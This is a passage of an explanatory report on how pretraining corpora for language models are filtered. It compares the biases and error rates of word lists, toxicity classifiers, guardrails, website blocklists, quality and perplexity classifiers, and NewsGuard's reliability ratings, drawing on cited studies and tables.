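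They then ran seven filters. Two are word lists, one from C4 and one of hateful expressions drawn from the Hatebase database. Three are toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective API, a classifier from the open corpus Dolma, and the program profanity-check. The last two are quality classifiers, which the researchers trained to select text resembling either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed.

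| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
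| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Their table supports this with two exceptions. The Hatebase list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and Perspective removed mentions of all the groups at nearly the same rate. Perspective removed 0.11% of the mentions of post-colonial women, or about six per sample.

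The quality classifiers did the opposite, removing a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. They also removed far more text, so they affect the final balance more. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. At the rates in the table, the C4 list would lower that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText classifier would raise it to 24.7%. The overall skew therefore runs in the opposite direction from the skew of the filters meant to reduce harm.

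The Wikipedia and OpenWebText classifiers both kept sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged at a higher rate than sentences overall, so the loss of men is not a by-product of removing abuse. The Wikipedia classifier kept more than 90% of the flagged sentences, compared with 85% of all sentences. The OpenWebText classifier kept 69.3% of the flagged sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences.

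Occupation explains part of the loss of women. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that is not one of the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples. Among post-colonial women, "model" is one of the five occupations removed most often. The filters were therefore partly doing what their users wanted, and whether the resulting skew is acceptable is a value judgment. The men removed had occupations similar to those of the men in the samples.

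Other removals are plain errors. The most frequently matched word on C4's list, "dick", is also a man's first name. The second most frequent match from the Hatebase list was the phrase "married to", so an ordinary sentence about a wedding can count as hateful.

Which text a filter removes also depends on the classifier. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%, so two developers who both report removing toxic text may have removed largely different text. The whole test covers only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, where Western men are overrepresented.

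### Flag rates for transgender and Central American mentions

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers groups as well as individuals. The researchers sampled the same crawl and searched single sentences for words for genders, nationalities and countries. They ran four filters: the two word lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails, models that check what a chatbot receives or writes once it is in use: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

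| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Central American mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues computed these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the figures don't mean that the C4 list removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. This selection can also reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose that 1,000 sentences mention group A, and that the word list flags 10 of them and the other filters flag 3 more. The list's rate among flagged sentences is 10/13, or 77%. In 1,000 sentences about group B, the list flags 20 and the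 other filters flag 21 more, so the rate is 20/41, or 49%. Group A has the higher rate even though the list removes twice as many sentences about group B.

The percentages are also inconsistent. If every sentence in the set was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. Some of the percentages must come from a different set of sentences or from different thresholds.

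The higher rates for transgender mentions in four systems are not four independent findings, because the C4 list's results correlate with those of all three guardrails, most strongly with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. If a dataset's sentences about transgender people contained more sexual vocabulary, all four rates would rise. The study is decent evidence that sexual word lists and guardrails flag the same kind of text, but weak evidence of how much text about transgender people filtering removes.

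The Central American figure is even stranger. The sexual word list matched 99.3% of these sentences and the list of hateful expressions matched 0.2%, which suggests that nearly all of them were sexual. An ambiguous word could be the reason, because the study found nationalities by matching strings of letters. Stranisci and colleagues say they dropped ambiguous mentions, but they do not list the words behind this region's figure or give its number of sentences. A rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences, but those may come from a few pages. The United Nations scheme that the study uses counts Mexico as part of Central America, and pornographic sites often sort videos by nationality, so a handful of such pages could produce the result. This explanation would also fit East Asian mentions, which have the next-highest rate at 82.2%. Until someone reads the sentences, it remains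 a guess, and the figure shouldn't count as evidence of bias against Central Americans.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students could note what harm might follow from keeping or removing a sentence. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so these percentages do not estimate the filters' error rate on ordinary web text. In practice, filters also often judge whole pages, and a sentence that looks harmless alone may come from a harmful page.

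The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance, was only 0.46:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

With an observed agreement *p*ₒ of 0.85, this implies a chance agreement *p*ₑ of about 0.72. Chance agreement is so high because both students usually chose to keep the sentence. They often disagreed about the sentences that at least one of them wanted to remove.

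The readers marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. The first group included an advertisement for webcam performers, and the second included one for escorts in Hyderabad. The two advertisements are hard to distinguish by their content, and the decisions depended on which harm the reader had in mind. The most common reason for keeping a sentence, given in 76 cases, was that it contained practical information. Dolma's classifier had flagged one of these sentences, which was about how doctors examine warts.

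### The harmful text that filters miss

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) found that filters also miss plenty of harmful text, which is a reason not to simply filter less. The paper divides pages into safe, "topical" (discussing something harmful) and "toxic" (promoting or providing it). A guide to recovery from an eating disorder is topical, and a page that encourages starvation is toxic. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply this scheme, and had it label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

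| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic, misinformation and similar | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Topical, sexual | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

By this count C4 has about half the toxic share of the raw crawl, and nearly all of the reduction is sexual material. The shares of hate and misinformation are higher in both filtered corpora than in the crawl. The filters removed many shopping sites and pages with poor-quality text, so articles and opinion, good and bad, make up a larger share of what remains.

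Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity of both corpora to keyword filtering, but FineWeb's developers describe filtering by web address, using the Toulouse list. This difference may explain the last row, where pages that discuss sexual matters without being pornographic have almost three times the share in FineWeb that they have in C4. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed pages on health and education, which would lower C4's share. But the two corpora also differ in many other filters, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

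Toxicity classifiers miss a lot as well. In a test on 491 pages labelled by two specialists, 80% of the pages Perspective flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 51% of the toxic pages. HateBERT found 29% of the toxic pages in a larger test set labelled using the GPT-4o instructions. Some of these misses are due to differing definitions, since Mendu and colleagues count fraud guides and health misinformation as toxic, and HateBERT wasn't designed to detect those.

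Their own instructions identified 79% of the toxic pages in the test, and 87% of the pages they labelled toxic were actually toxic. About a third of the test pages were toxic, compared with a few percent of pages on the web. False alarms make up a larger part of what a filter flags when toxic pages are rarer, so the shares in the table could be much too high or much too low.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a word list can remove the wart clinic and keep the fluent, polite page that sells a fake cancer cure. A filter that separates the two better would help, and Mendu and colleagues offer a small model for this. In their test, it found 88% of toxic sexual pages but only 44% of toxic pages with hate or violence, often because it could not distinguish a report of hatred from hatred itself.

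### Audits of website lists

Direct audits of website lists on training data are rare. Besides the inspection of the most-matched entries for RefinedWeb, there is a small audit by Abadji and colleagues, who used the Toulouse adult list to label pages in the OSCAR corpus. The list labelled 32,870 of the 52 million French pages, or 0.06%. They read the first 100 labelled pages and found 23 that were not pornographic. If those pages were as good as a random sample, between 16% and 32% of all the labels were wrong. Most of the mistakes were on sites that did not belong on the list at all, and Abadji and colleagues suppose that adult sites had once used those addresses. A word list can't make this kind of error because it is matched only against the page's current text.

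Two of the 23 pages were on LGBTQI+ sites. Abadji and colleagues also looked for tetu.com, the site of the French gay magazine *Têtu*, and found that it accounted for 1,063 of the labelled pages, or 3.2%. They suspect that the list also misses much pornography, because an audit of an earlier OSCAR version found a larger share of pornography than the list labelled.

*To Block Or Not To Block?* (Liberato, Affinito and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't concern AI, tested six parental-control products on a million popular domains. Some let through up to 96% of the sites in sensitive categories. On a Netgear router, a third of the domains blocked for adults were accessible under the stricter setting for children. The commercial service used to classify the sites had no category for 8% of the 100,000 most popular domains and about 24% of the rest, so small sites are less likely to have been classified.

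Wrongly blocked sites often resemble the pages that word lists remove. Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* found that British internet providers' filters had at some point blocked at least 59 sites offering support after domestic violence or sexual abuse. It also found over 1,700 sites for wedding services that may have been blocked by mistake. These counts include only errors that people reported or searched for, so they don't give an error rate. When the internet company Cloudflare launched a family filter with categories licensed from outside suppliers, the filter blocked LGBTQIA+ sites because the company had chosen the wrong feed.

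Word lists can also cause such errors directly. Citizen Lab's *Blue Coat Errors* (2014) lists sites that a commercial filter had classed as pornography, including gambiawomen.org, dicksofamerica.org and a site that quoted survey figures on teenagers' sexual behaviour. Words in the sites' names or on their front pages probably triggered the classification. Compilers who find candidates by keyword, as the maintainers of the Toulouse list partly do, can end up blocking a whole site because of one word.

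The findings about text filters therefore apply only partly to website lists. There is evidence that both wrongly remove LGBTQ+ material, though no audit of either compares the removal rate for this material with the rate for similar pages on other subjects. The dialect figures do not apply to website lists. A website list removes pages regardless of how they are written, so it would affect a dialect only if its speakers wrote mainly on listed sites, which none of these audits examined. The same is true of the figures on women and transgender people.

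The two lists also differ in scale. If 23% of the Toulouse labels in French were wrong, the list mislabelled about 15 pages in every 100,000. C4's word list removed about 5,200 pages in every 100,000 that were outside the sexual clusters. That is several hundred times as many, although some of those pages were hateful and the two corpora are in different languages. The losses from a website list are more concentrated, however. A developer who drops every page on the Toulouse list loses all of *Têtu*, whereas C4's word list would have removed only some of a magazine's articles.

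## Quality classifiers that favour some kinds of website

A quality classifier can remove nearly all of a site's pages from a training corpus even if the site is on no blocklist. It scores each page separately, but pages on the same site tend to share a subject, style and layout, so they tend to get similar scores. Ostendorff (see the first section) found that differences between hosts account for about half of the variation in quality scores. If most of a site's pages score below the cut-off, the effect is much the same as that of a blocklist entry, except that nobody chose to exclude the site and its owner has no entry to look up and contest.

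### From examples to a score

To build a quality classifier, a developer collects one set of pages that count as good and another that count as ordinary or bad, then trains a small model to tell them apart. Most of the value judgment lies in choosing the good set. For GPT-3, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI used WebText (GPT-2's collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to), Wikipedia and a corpus of books as the good set, and unfiltered Common Crawl as the other. A low score from this classifier therefore means that a page looks more like the average web page than like an encyclopedia, a book or something popular on Reddit, not that it resembles spam.

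Later developers picked other examples. For the first LLaMA model, Meta used pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. Microsoft's Phi models showed how much a model could learn from "textbook-quality" text (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026, *Repetition over Diversity*). *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes two newer classifiers. For FineWeb-Edu, the makers of FineWeb had a large language model, Llama 3, rate web pages for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. The DCLM classifier, from *DataComp-LM* (2024), learned from a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, so it favours, roughly, pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

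OpenAI's classifier was a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

*x*ᵢ is the number of times word *i* occurs on the page, *w*ᵢ is that word's weight and *b* is a constant. Training raises the weights of words that are more common in the good set. If the two sets are the same size, a score of 0.5 means the page's words are as typical of one set as of the other. The score reflects whether the page is true, useful or well argued only as far as word counts reveal it.

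The developer then decides which scores are high enough to keep a page. RedPajama uses a fixed cut-off of 0.25 for a classifier like LLaMA's. DCLM keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents, so whether a page stays depends partly on what else is in the crawl.

### GPT-3's random threshold

OpenAI used neither a fixed score nor a fixed percentage. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution and kept the page if that number was greater than 1 − *s*. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI's code calls, the chance of drawing a number above *x* is (1 + *x*)^−α, where α is a setting that the developer chooses. Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives the chance that a page stays:

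$$P(\text{keep})=(2-s)^{-\alpha}$$

OpenAI chose α = 9. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus, reports the same rule with α = 3.

| Page's score | Kept with α = 9 (GPT-3) | Kept with α = 3 (the Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

If a site has 1,000 pages that all score about 0.5, GPT-3's rule keeps 26 of them on average. A site with 20 such pages has a 59% chance of losing them all. These pages are no closer to the bad set than to the good one, but the rule removes them almost as completely as a blocklist would.

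OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the pages that passed less often than on the favoured sources. Common Crawl supplied 82% of the tokens OpenAI collected but only 60% of those used in training, because OpenAI repeated the smaller collections. On average, a Common Crawl page that passed the filter was used 0.44 times and a Wikipedia article 3.4 times. Once the chance of passing the filter is included, a Wikipedia article was used about 300 times as often as a web page with a score of 0.5.

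OpenAI used a random threshold to keep mostly high-scoring pages while still including some that looked unlike the good examples. It set α so that the scores of the kept pages resembled those of WebText. The Pile's makers chose α to get the amount of text they needed. With their classifier, α = 9 would have kept 6% of the pages, and α = 3 kept 24%. Because of this size target, a page from an ordinary-looking site was eleven times as likely to get into the Pile as a page with the same score was to get into GPT-3's data.

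GPT-3's quality filter is old, but it remains the best-documented one used for a large commercial model, and researchers have rebuilt it to see what it removes. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives too little detail about filtering for anyone to reproduce the process.

### School newspapers in rich and poor places

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, first examined the examples of high-quality text, using OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. One per cent of its 311,000 domains supply 75% of the pages. The ten largest, nearly all of them news outlets, supply a tenth, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top and the *Daily Mail* in ninth place. Reddit's users picked the links. In a 2016 survey of those users, 71% were male and 59% were under 30, while 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. These figures describe the people whose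 taste OpenAI adopted as its standard, but don't prove that the pages lean the same way.

The team trained their own copy of the classifier, using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text and a 2019 web crawl as the comparison set. It classified 91.7% of unseen pages correctly. They then applied it to 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. These articles suit the purpose because they share a genre and, in this sample, a website template, but come from places that differ widely and that the census describes in detail.

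An article's subject made a large difference to its quality score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

The place made a smaller but consistent difference. For 968 schools, Gururangan and colleagues fitted the average score to several local characteristics at once:

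- moving from an entirely rural to an entirely urban county adds 6.9 points;
- ten percentage points more adults with a college degree add 0.6;
- doubling the median home value adds 1.0;
- doubling the number of pupils adds 0.6.

Suppose one school is in a city where 60% of adults have degrees, and another is in a rural county where 20% do. The city's homes cost four times as much, and its school has four times as many pupils. Together, these four differences would raise the scores of the city school's articles by about 12 points. If the rural school newspaper's articles all scored 0.30 and the city paper's all scored 0.42, GPT-3's rule would keep only 0.8% of the rural articles and 1.6% of the city ones. The city paper's share is twice as large because the rule uses a ninth power, which magnifies small differences in score.

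Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also had higher scores. These counties tend to be more urban and educated, so the raw correlation doesn't show that the classifier responds to politics. All the local characteristics together account for only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

The classifier's scores agree poorly with human judgments of writing quality. The school newspaper data can't show this, because nobody graded the articles by hand. Richer schools may simply produce better-written newspapers, in which case the filter would be working as intended. But Gururangan and colleagues also had 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, with the examiners' marks, and the correlation between mark and quality score was only 0.12. The essay question affected the score far more. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points above those on the question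 used for comparison. The classifier also gave Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry lower scores than fan fiction.

Their test on news is the most relevant to lists of websites. They compared the scores of 9,900 articles from outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check considers factually reliable with those of 7,700 articles from outlets it considers unreliable, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.085). If the test used all of these articles, that *p*-value means that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that pass would differ by at most about 2 percentage points at any cut-off. The classifier scores style, and unreliable outlets write in the style of news, so a developer who wants to exclude them needs another method.

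### Ten filters on ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of websites than school newspapers by using the pages many sites have to describe their owners. They took 10.3 million English-language sites with such a page from 24 crawls and picked one other page at random from each site. They used programs to identify each site's subject, its country and, for individuals, their occupation from the descriptions. In a manual check, the country labels were 91% accurate.

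They ran ten filters on the random pages. Four detect language, one applies rules on length, repetition and symbols from DeepMind's Gopher model, and five score a page by its similarity to chosen text. For those last five, the table shows two occupations with a high share of pages kept when a developer keeps only the top 10% of all pages, and two with a high share removed when a developer drops the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, every figure would be 10%.

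| Good examples | Kept in the top 10% | Dropped in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| Reddit links | game developer 43%, data scientist 35% | home inspector 31%, realtor 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia, classifier | laureate 35%, soprano 33% | wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |
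| Wikipedia, perplexity | law clerk 30%, litigator 26% | jewelry designer 17%, lighting designer 16% |

The classifiers favour pages similar to the ones they were given as good examples. Those trained on pages that Reddit links to favour the websites of people who make games and software, and those trained on Wikipedia favour musicians and prizewinners. News sites were the most favoured subject under all three classifiers whose examples include pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers act as filters for subject matter. Home inspectors' websites do badly under four of the five classifiers, though it seems unlikely that home inspectors write worse English than game developers.

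All ten filters favoured individuals' sites over organisations' sites, partly because so many organisations' pages are shops and product lists. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. The sites of people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its sites' scores.

A site's region affects how often filters remove its pages, especially when the filter is a language detector. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. CLD2, a language detector used for the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although another detector had already classed pages from every site in the study as English. This is partly because 29% of the East Asian sites sell equipment, a subject that gets low scores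 in every region. But Asian sites still had the lowest scores from all four language detectors when subject and length were held constant. Some of their pages contain a second language, and the detectors mistake some names of people, places and products for another language. A site's subject generally affected its scores from the quality classifiers more than its region did.

The study includes only one page per site besides the self-description, so it can't show how many sites the filters would remove entirely. It also tested each filter separately, whereas real pipelines apply several in a row.

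### What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep

Both of these studies concern classifiers from before 2024. Wettig and colleagues measured how selecting text with the two newer classifiers changes the make-up of a corpus. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had a large model label a sample of pages, and trained small models to label the rest of a 200-billion-token corpus. They then selected the 30 billion tokens (15%) that each classifier scored highest. They report each category's share of the corpus before and after selection, which makes it possible to calculate how much of each category was kept. A classifier whose scores were unrelated to topic and format would keep 15% of every category.

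| Kind of text | Share of the corpus | FineWeb-Edu keeps | DCLM keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 58% | 31% |
| Health | 6.5% | 33% | 18% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 16% | 24% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 3% | 16% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 8% | 6% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 2% | 4% |
| *By format:* | | | |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 10% | 43% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 8% | 22% |
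| News articles | 9.0% | 11% | 7% |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4% | 11% | 3% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5% | 4% |

FineWeb-Edu keeps about 2% of the text from a typical fashion site, close to the share GPT-3's rule keeps from a site whose pages score 0.5. Losing the rest matters little for a science tutor, but it may leave a general assistant poor at answering questions about clothes.

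The older classifiers, trained on links from Reddit and Wikipedia, scored news sites highest. The newer ones, trained on educational ratings and chatbot answers, both keep news articles at a below-average rate. The comparison isn't exact, because Lucy and colleagues sorted whole sites by their self-descriptions, while Wettig and colleagues count interviews, editorials and long reads as separate formats from news articles. Still, a local newspaper that did well under a filter like GPT-3's may do badly under DCLM's, even with the same content.

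DCLM raises the share of political text but cuts news articles by more than half. Politics makes up 12.4% of the tokens it selects and news articles on all subjects make up 3.9%, so at least two thirds of the political text must come from other sources, probably blogs, essays and comment sections.

The two classifiers also differ in how much they keep. FineWeb-Edu keeps 3% of entertainment content and 10% of creative writing, while DCLM keeps 16% and 43%. Developers describe both selections as "high quality", but one could include most of a site and the other almost none of it.

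### Perplexity filters and dialect

Some developers score pages with a language model instead of a classifier. *CCNet* (2019), which describes a pipeline from Facebook's researchers, proposed training a small language model on Wikipedia and measuring how well it predicts each web page. The measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

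Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 100 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. CCNet trained such models for 48 languages and split each language's pages into thirds, with the most Wikipedia-like text in the first.

Perplexity filtering tests pages differently from a classifier, even if both use examples from Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the two methods' average topic scores. Perplexity filtering also removes different pages than simple rules do. The Dolma team preferred rules to quality classifiers, and was surprised to find that the rules left the proportions of CCNet's three groups unchanged (*Dolma*, 2024).

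Perplexity can be high because text is garbled or because it is unfamiliar to the model. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured the second effect with pairs of reasoning problems that have the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English. All nine models tested, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, predicted the African American English version less well. The average gap was 0.56 nats (natural-log units) per token, which makes the perplexity e^0.56 ≈ 1.75 times as high.

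Yang did not test any filters, so the effect on filtering is an inference. If a Wikipedia-trained model behaved like these nine, a page in African American English would need to be much more predictable in every other respect to land in the same third as its standard equivalent. The gap might well be larger for a Wikipedia-trained model, since the nine had trained on far more varied text, but none of these studies measured it. This disadvantage would add to the dialect's losses from C4's word list.

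The same ambiguity affects a common way of checking filters. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, tested its rule-based filters by having four language models predict samples of the removed pages and 10,000 of the pages that remained. All four predicted the removed pages less well, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the filters remove "genuinely low-quality text". That is probably right for most of the pages. But the models would also do worse on regional slang or a page in two languages, so the test can't show that the filters spared such text, and someone would have to read a sample of the removed pages to find out.

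### The benchmark gains

Developers use these classifiers because the resulting models do better on tests. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each selection and gave them nine standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Easy has school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. The last column shows perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary pages from the unselected corpus.

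| Training data | Average of nine tests | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 51.6 | 30.3 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 34.3 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 14.7 |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 33.4 | 71.4 | 59.0 | 14.0 |
| Tuned mix of topics and formats | 54.6 | 32.7 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 12.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu within the tuned mix | 56.2 | 34.2 | 72.2 | 62.5 | 13.8 |
| DCLM within the tuned mix | 56.1 | 33.8 | 73.4 | 63.1 | 13.7 |

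A gain of 2.6 or 3.5 points for the same computing budget is worth having, and a gain of almost 10 points on school science is large. Judged by these tests alone, the developers' case is strong.

But the classifiers partly select the same topics that raise scores on the tests. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of data to find out which topics help with which test. For MMLU, the best mix had 6.4 times the usual share of science and technology and almost no sport or fashion, which resembles what FineWeb-Edu selects. For HellaSwag, the best mix had 2.8 times as much about homes and hobbies and twice as much about fashion. FineWeb-Edu removes those subjects, and the model trained on its selection did worse on HellaSwag than the model trained with no selection. If the field had chosen HellaSwag as its main measure of knowledge, home inspectors' websites might now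 count as high-quality text.

Wettig and colleagues copied the topic and format shares of FineWeb-Edu's selection but drew the pages within each category at random. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing subjects and formats that raise test scores, and little from picking better pages about a given subject. For DCLM, the same procedure recovered only 35%, so more of that classifier's benefit comes from which pages it picks within each category.

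The last three rows of the table show that, with the mix of categories held fixed, choosing pages by either classifier's score adds about 1.5 points over choosing at random. Both classifiers pick out more useful pages within a category, perhaps ones with fewer errors or fuller explanations. A developer can use the scores this way and still decide by hand how much fashion, politics or sport the corpus should contain. Olmo 3's developers did roughly that when they set a share for each topic and used quality scores only within topics. Choosing the shares is also a value judgment, but other people can see it and dispute it.

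More filtering isn't always better, even by the developers' own measure. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes models trained on equal amounts of text filtered by GPT-3's rule at different strengths. Aggressive filtering made the results on tasks worse, as Gururangan and colleagues report. The perplexity column also shows that models trained on the classifiers' selections are worse at predicting the ordinary web, which includes most of what the home inspectors and quilters wrote. The nine tests don't measure this, nor do they measure how a model handles dialect or what it knows about a particular town's affairs.

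### German pages and translated tests

English has so much web text that a developer can discard 90% of it and still have trillions of tokens, but the same filter might leave too little German text to train on. Aynetdinov and colleagues tested whether strict selection is still worthwhile in German. They started from the 496 million German pages in FineWeb2 and trained three classifiers on ratings by language models: one for coherent text, one for informative text and one for educational text modelled on FineWeb-Edu. About 5% of the pages passed all three. They then trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens from each selection, repeating the text where a selection was too small to reach that total.

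| Selection | Share of pages that qualify | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 61% | 36.5 |
| Informative | 9% | 38.0 |
| Educational | 6% | 38.6 |
| All three | 5% | 39.2 |

The strictest selection gave the best results, even though the model read each page between three and four times. Its advantage was slightly larger with a model of 1 billion parameters and also appeared outside multiple-choice tests. After fine-tuning on German instructions, the small model trained on the strictest selection answered 14% of 1,000 unseen prompts correctly, compared with 9% for the one trained on random pages, as judged by three language models.

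The first two rows matter most to a site owner. Removing incoherent pages gave 2.1 of the 4.9 points and left 61% of the pages eligible. The other 2.8 points required dropping more than nine in ten of those coherent pages. People could reasonably disagree about these pages, since their only fault is that they teach or inform too little by the raters' standard.

The test scores also reflect an English-language standard. The team machine-translated five of the six German tests from English, and the largest gain, 9.5 points, came on ARC-Easy. A model could improve on all of these translated tests without learning anything more about German towns, laws or newspapers. Aynetdinov and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests for bias. They see no reason in principle why the approach should fail in other languages, but note that the language models that rate the pages are less reliable in some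 languages.

Two other teams had already picked "high-quality" pages from the same German collection by their own criteria. With the same training budget, models trained on the two selections scored 37.3 and 33.1, and the second score is worse than that of a model trained on random pages. The "high-quality" label is therefore weak evidence of quality until someone has tested the selection.

Aynetdinov and colleagues added 6 billion tokens of German news, collected directly from publishers' sites, to the training data for their final model. This model scored higher than the version without news on four of the six tests, but lower on ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge. It also trained on 30 billion more tokens in total and could process longer passages, so the news may not account for all of the improvement.

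## News-reliability ratings as a filter

A quality classifier like GPT-3's doesn't separate reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, so a developer who wants to exclude the unreliable ones from a corpus needs the judgment of people who read the sites. Several organisations sell or publish such judgments as reliability ratings. A developer can turn these ratings into a blocklist by setting a minimum score and excluding every site below it.

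The best-known rater is NewsGuard, a New York company that the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018. It sells its ratings to advertisers, technology companies and readers, who see each site's score beside links in their browser. By February 2026 it had rated 38,742 news sources, 12,765 of them websites, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in its lawsuit against the US government.

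In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, NewsGuard (2023) began offering its ratings to AI developers under the slogan "Training Machines with Trust Data". To promote them, it reported that its analysts had prompted ChatGPT with 100 false stories and received false or misleading claims in 80 cases. The announcement proposed using the ratings in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples that people have labelled, and showing them next to the sources a chatbot cites. It did not propose dropping low-rated sites from pretraining data. A newer sales page, *Detox Your AI*, is broader and offers ratings of 35,000 sources for model training as well as for chatbots that search the web.

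### Nine pass-or-fail criteria

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria and gives reasons for passing or failing each one. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none, and its score is the sum of those points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
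| Effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 |
| Disclosure of who is in charge and of conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names of writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

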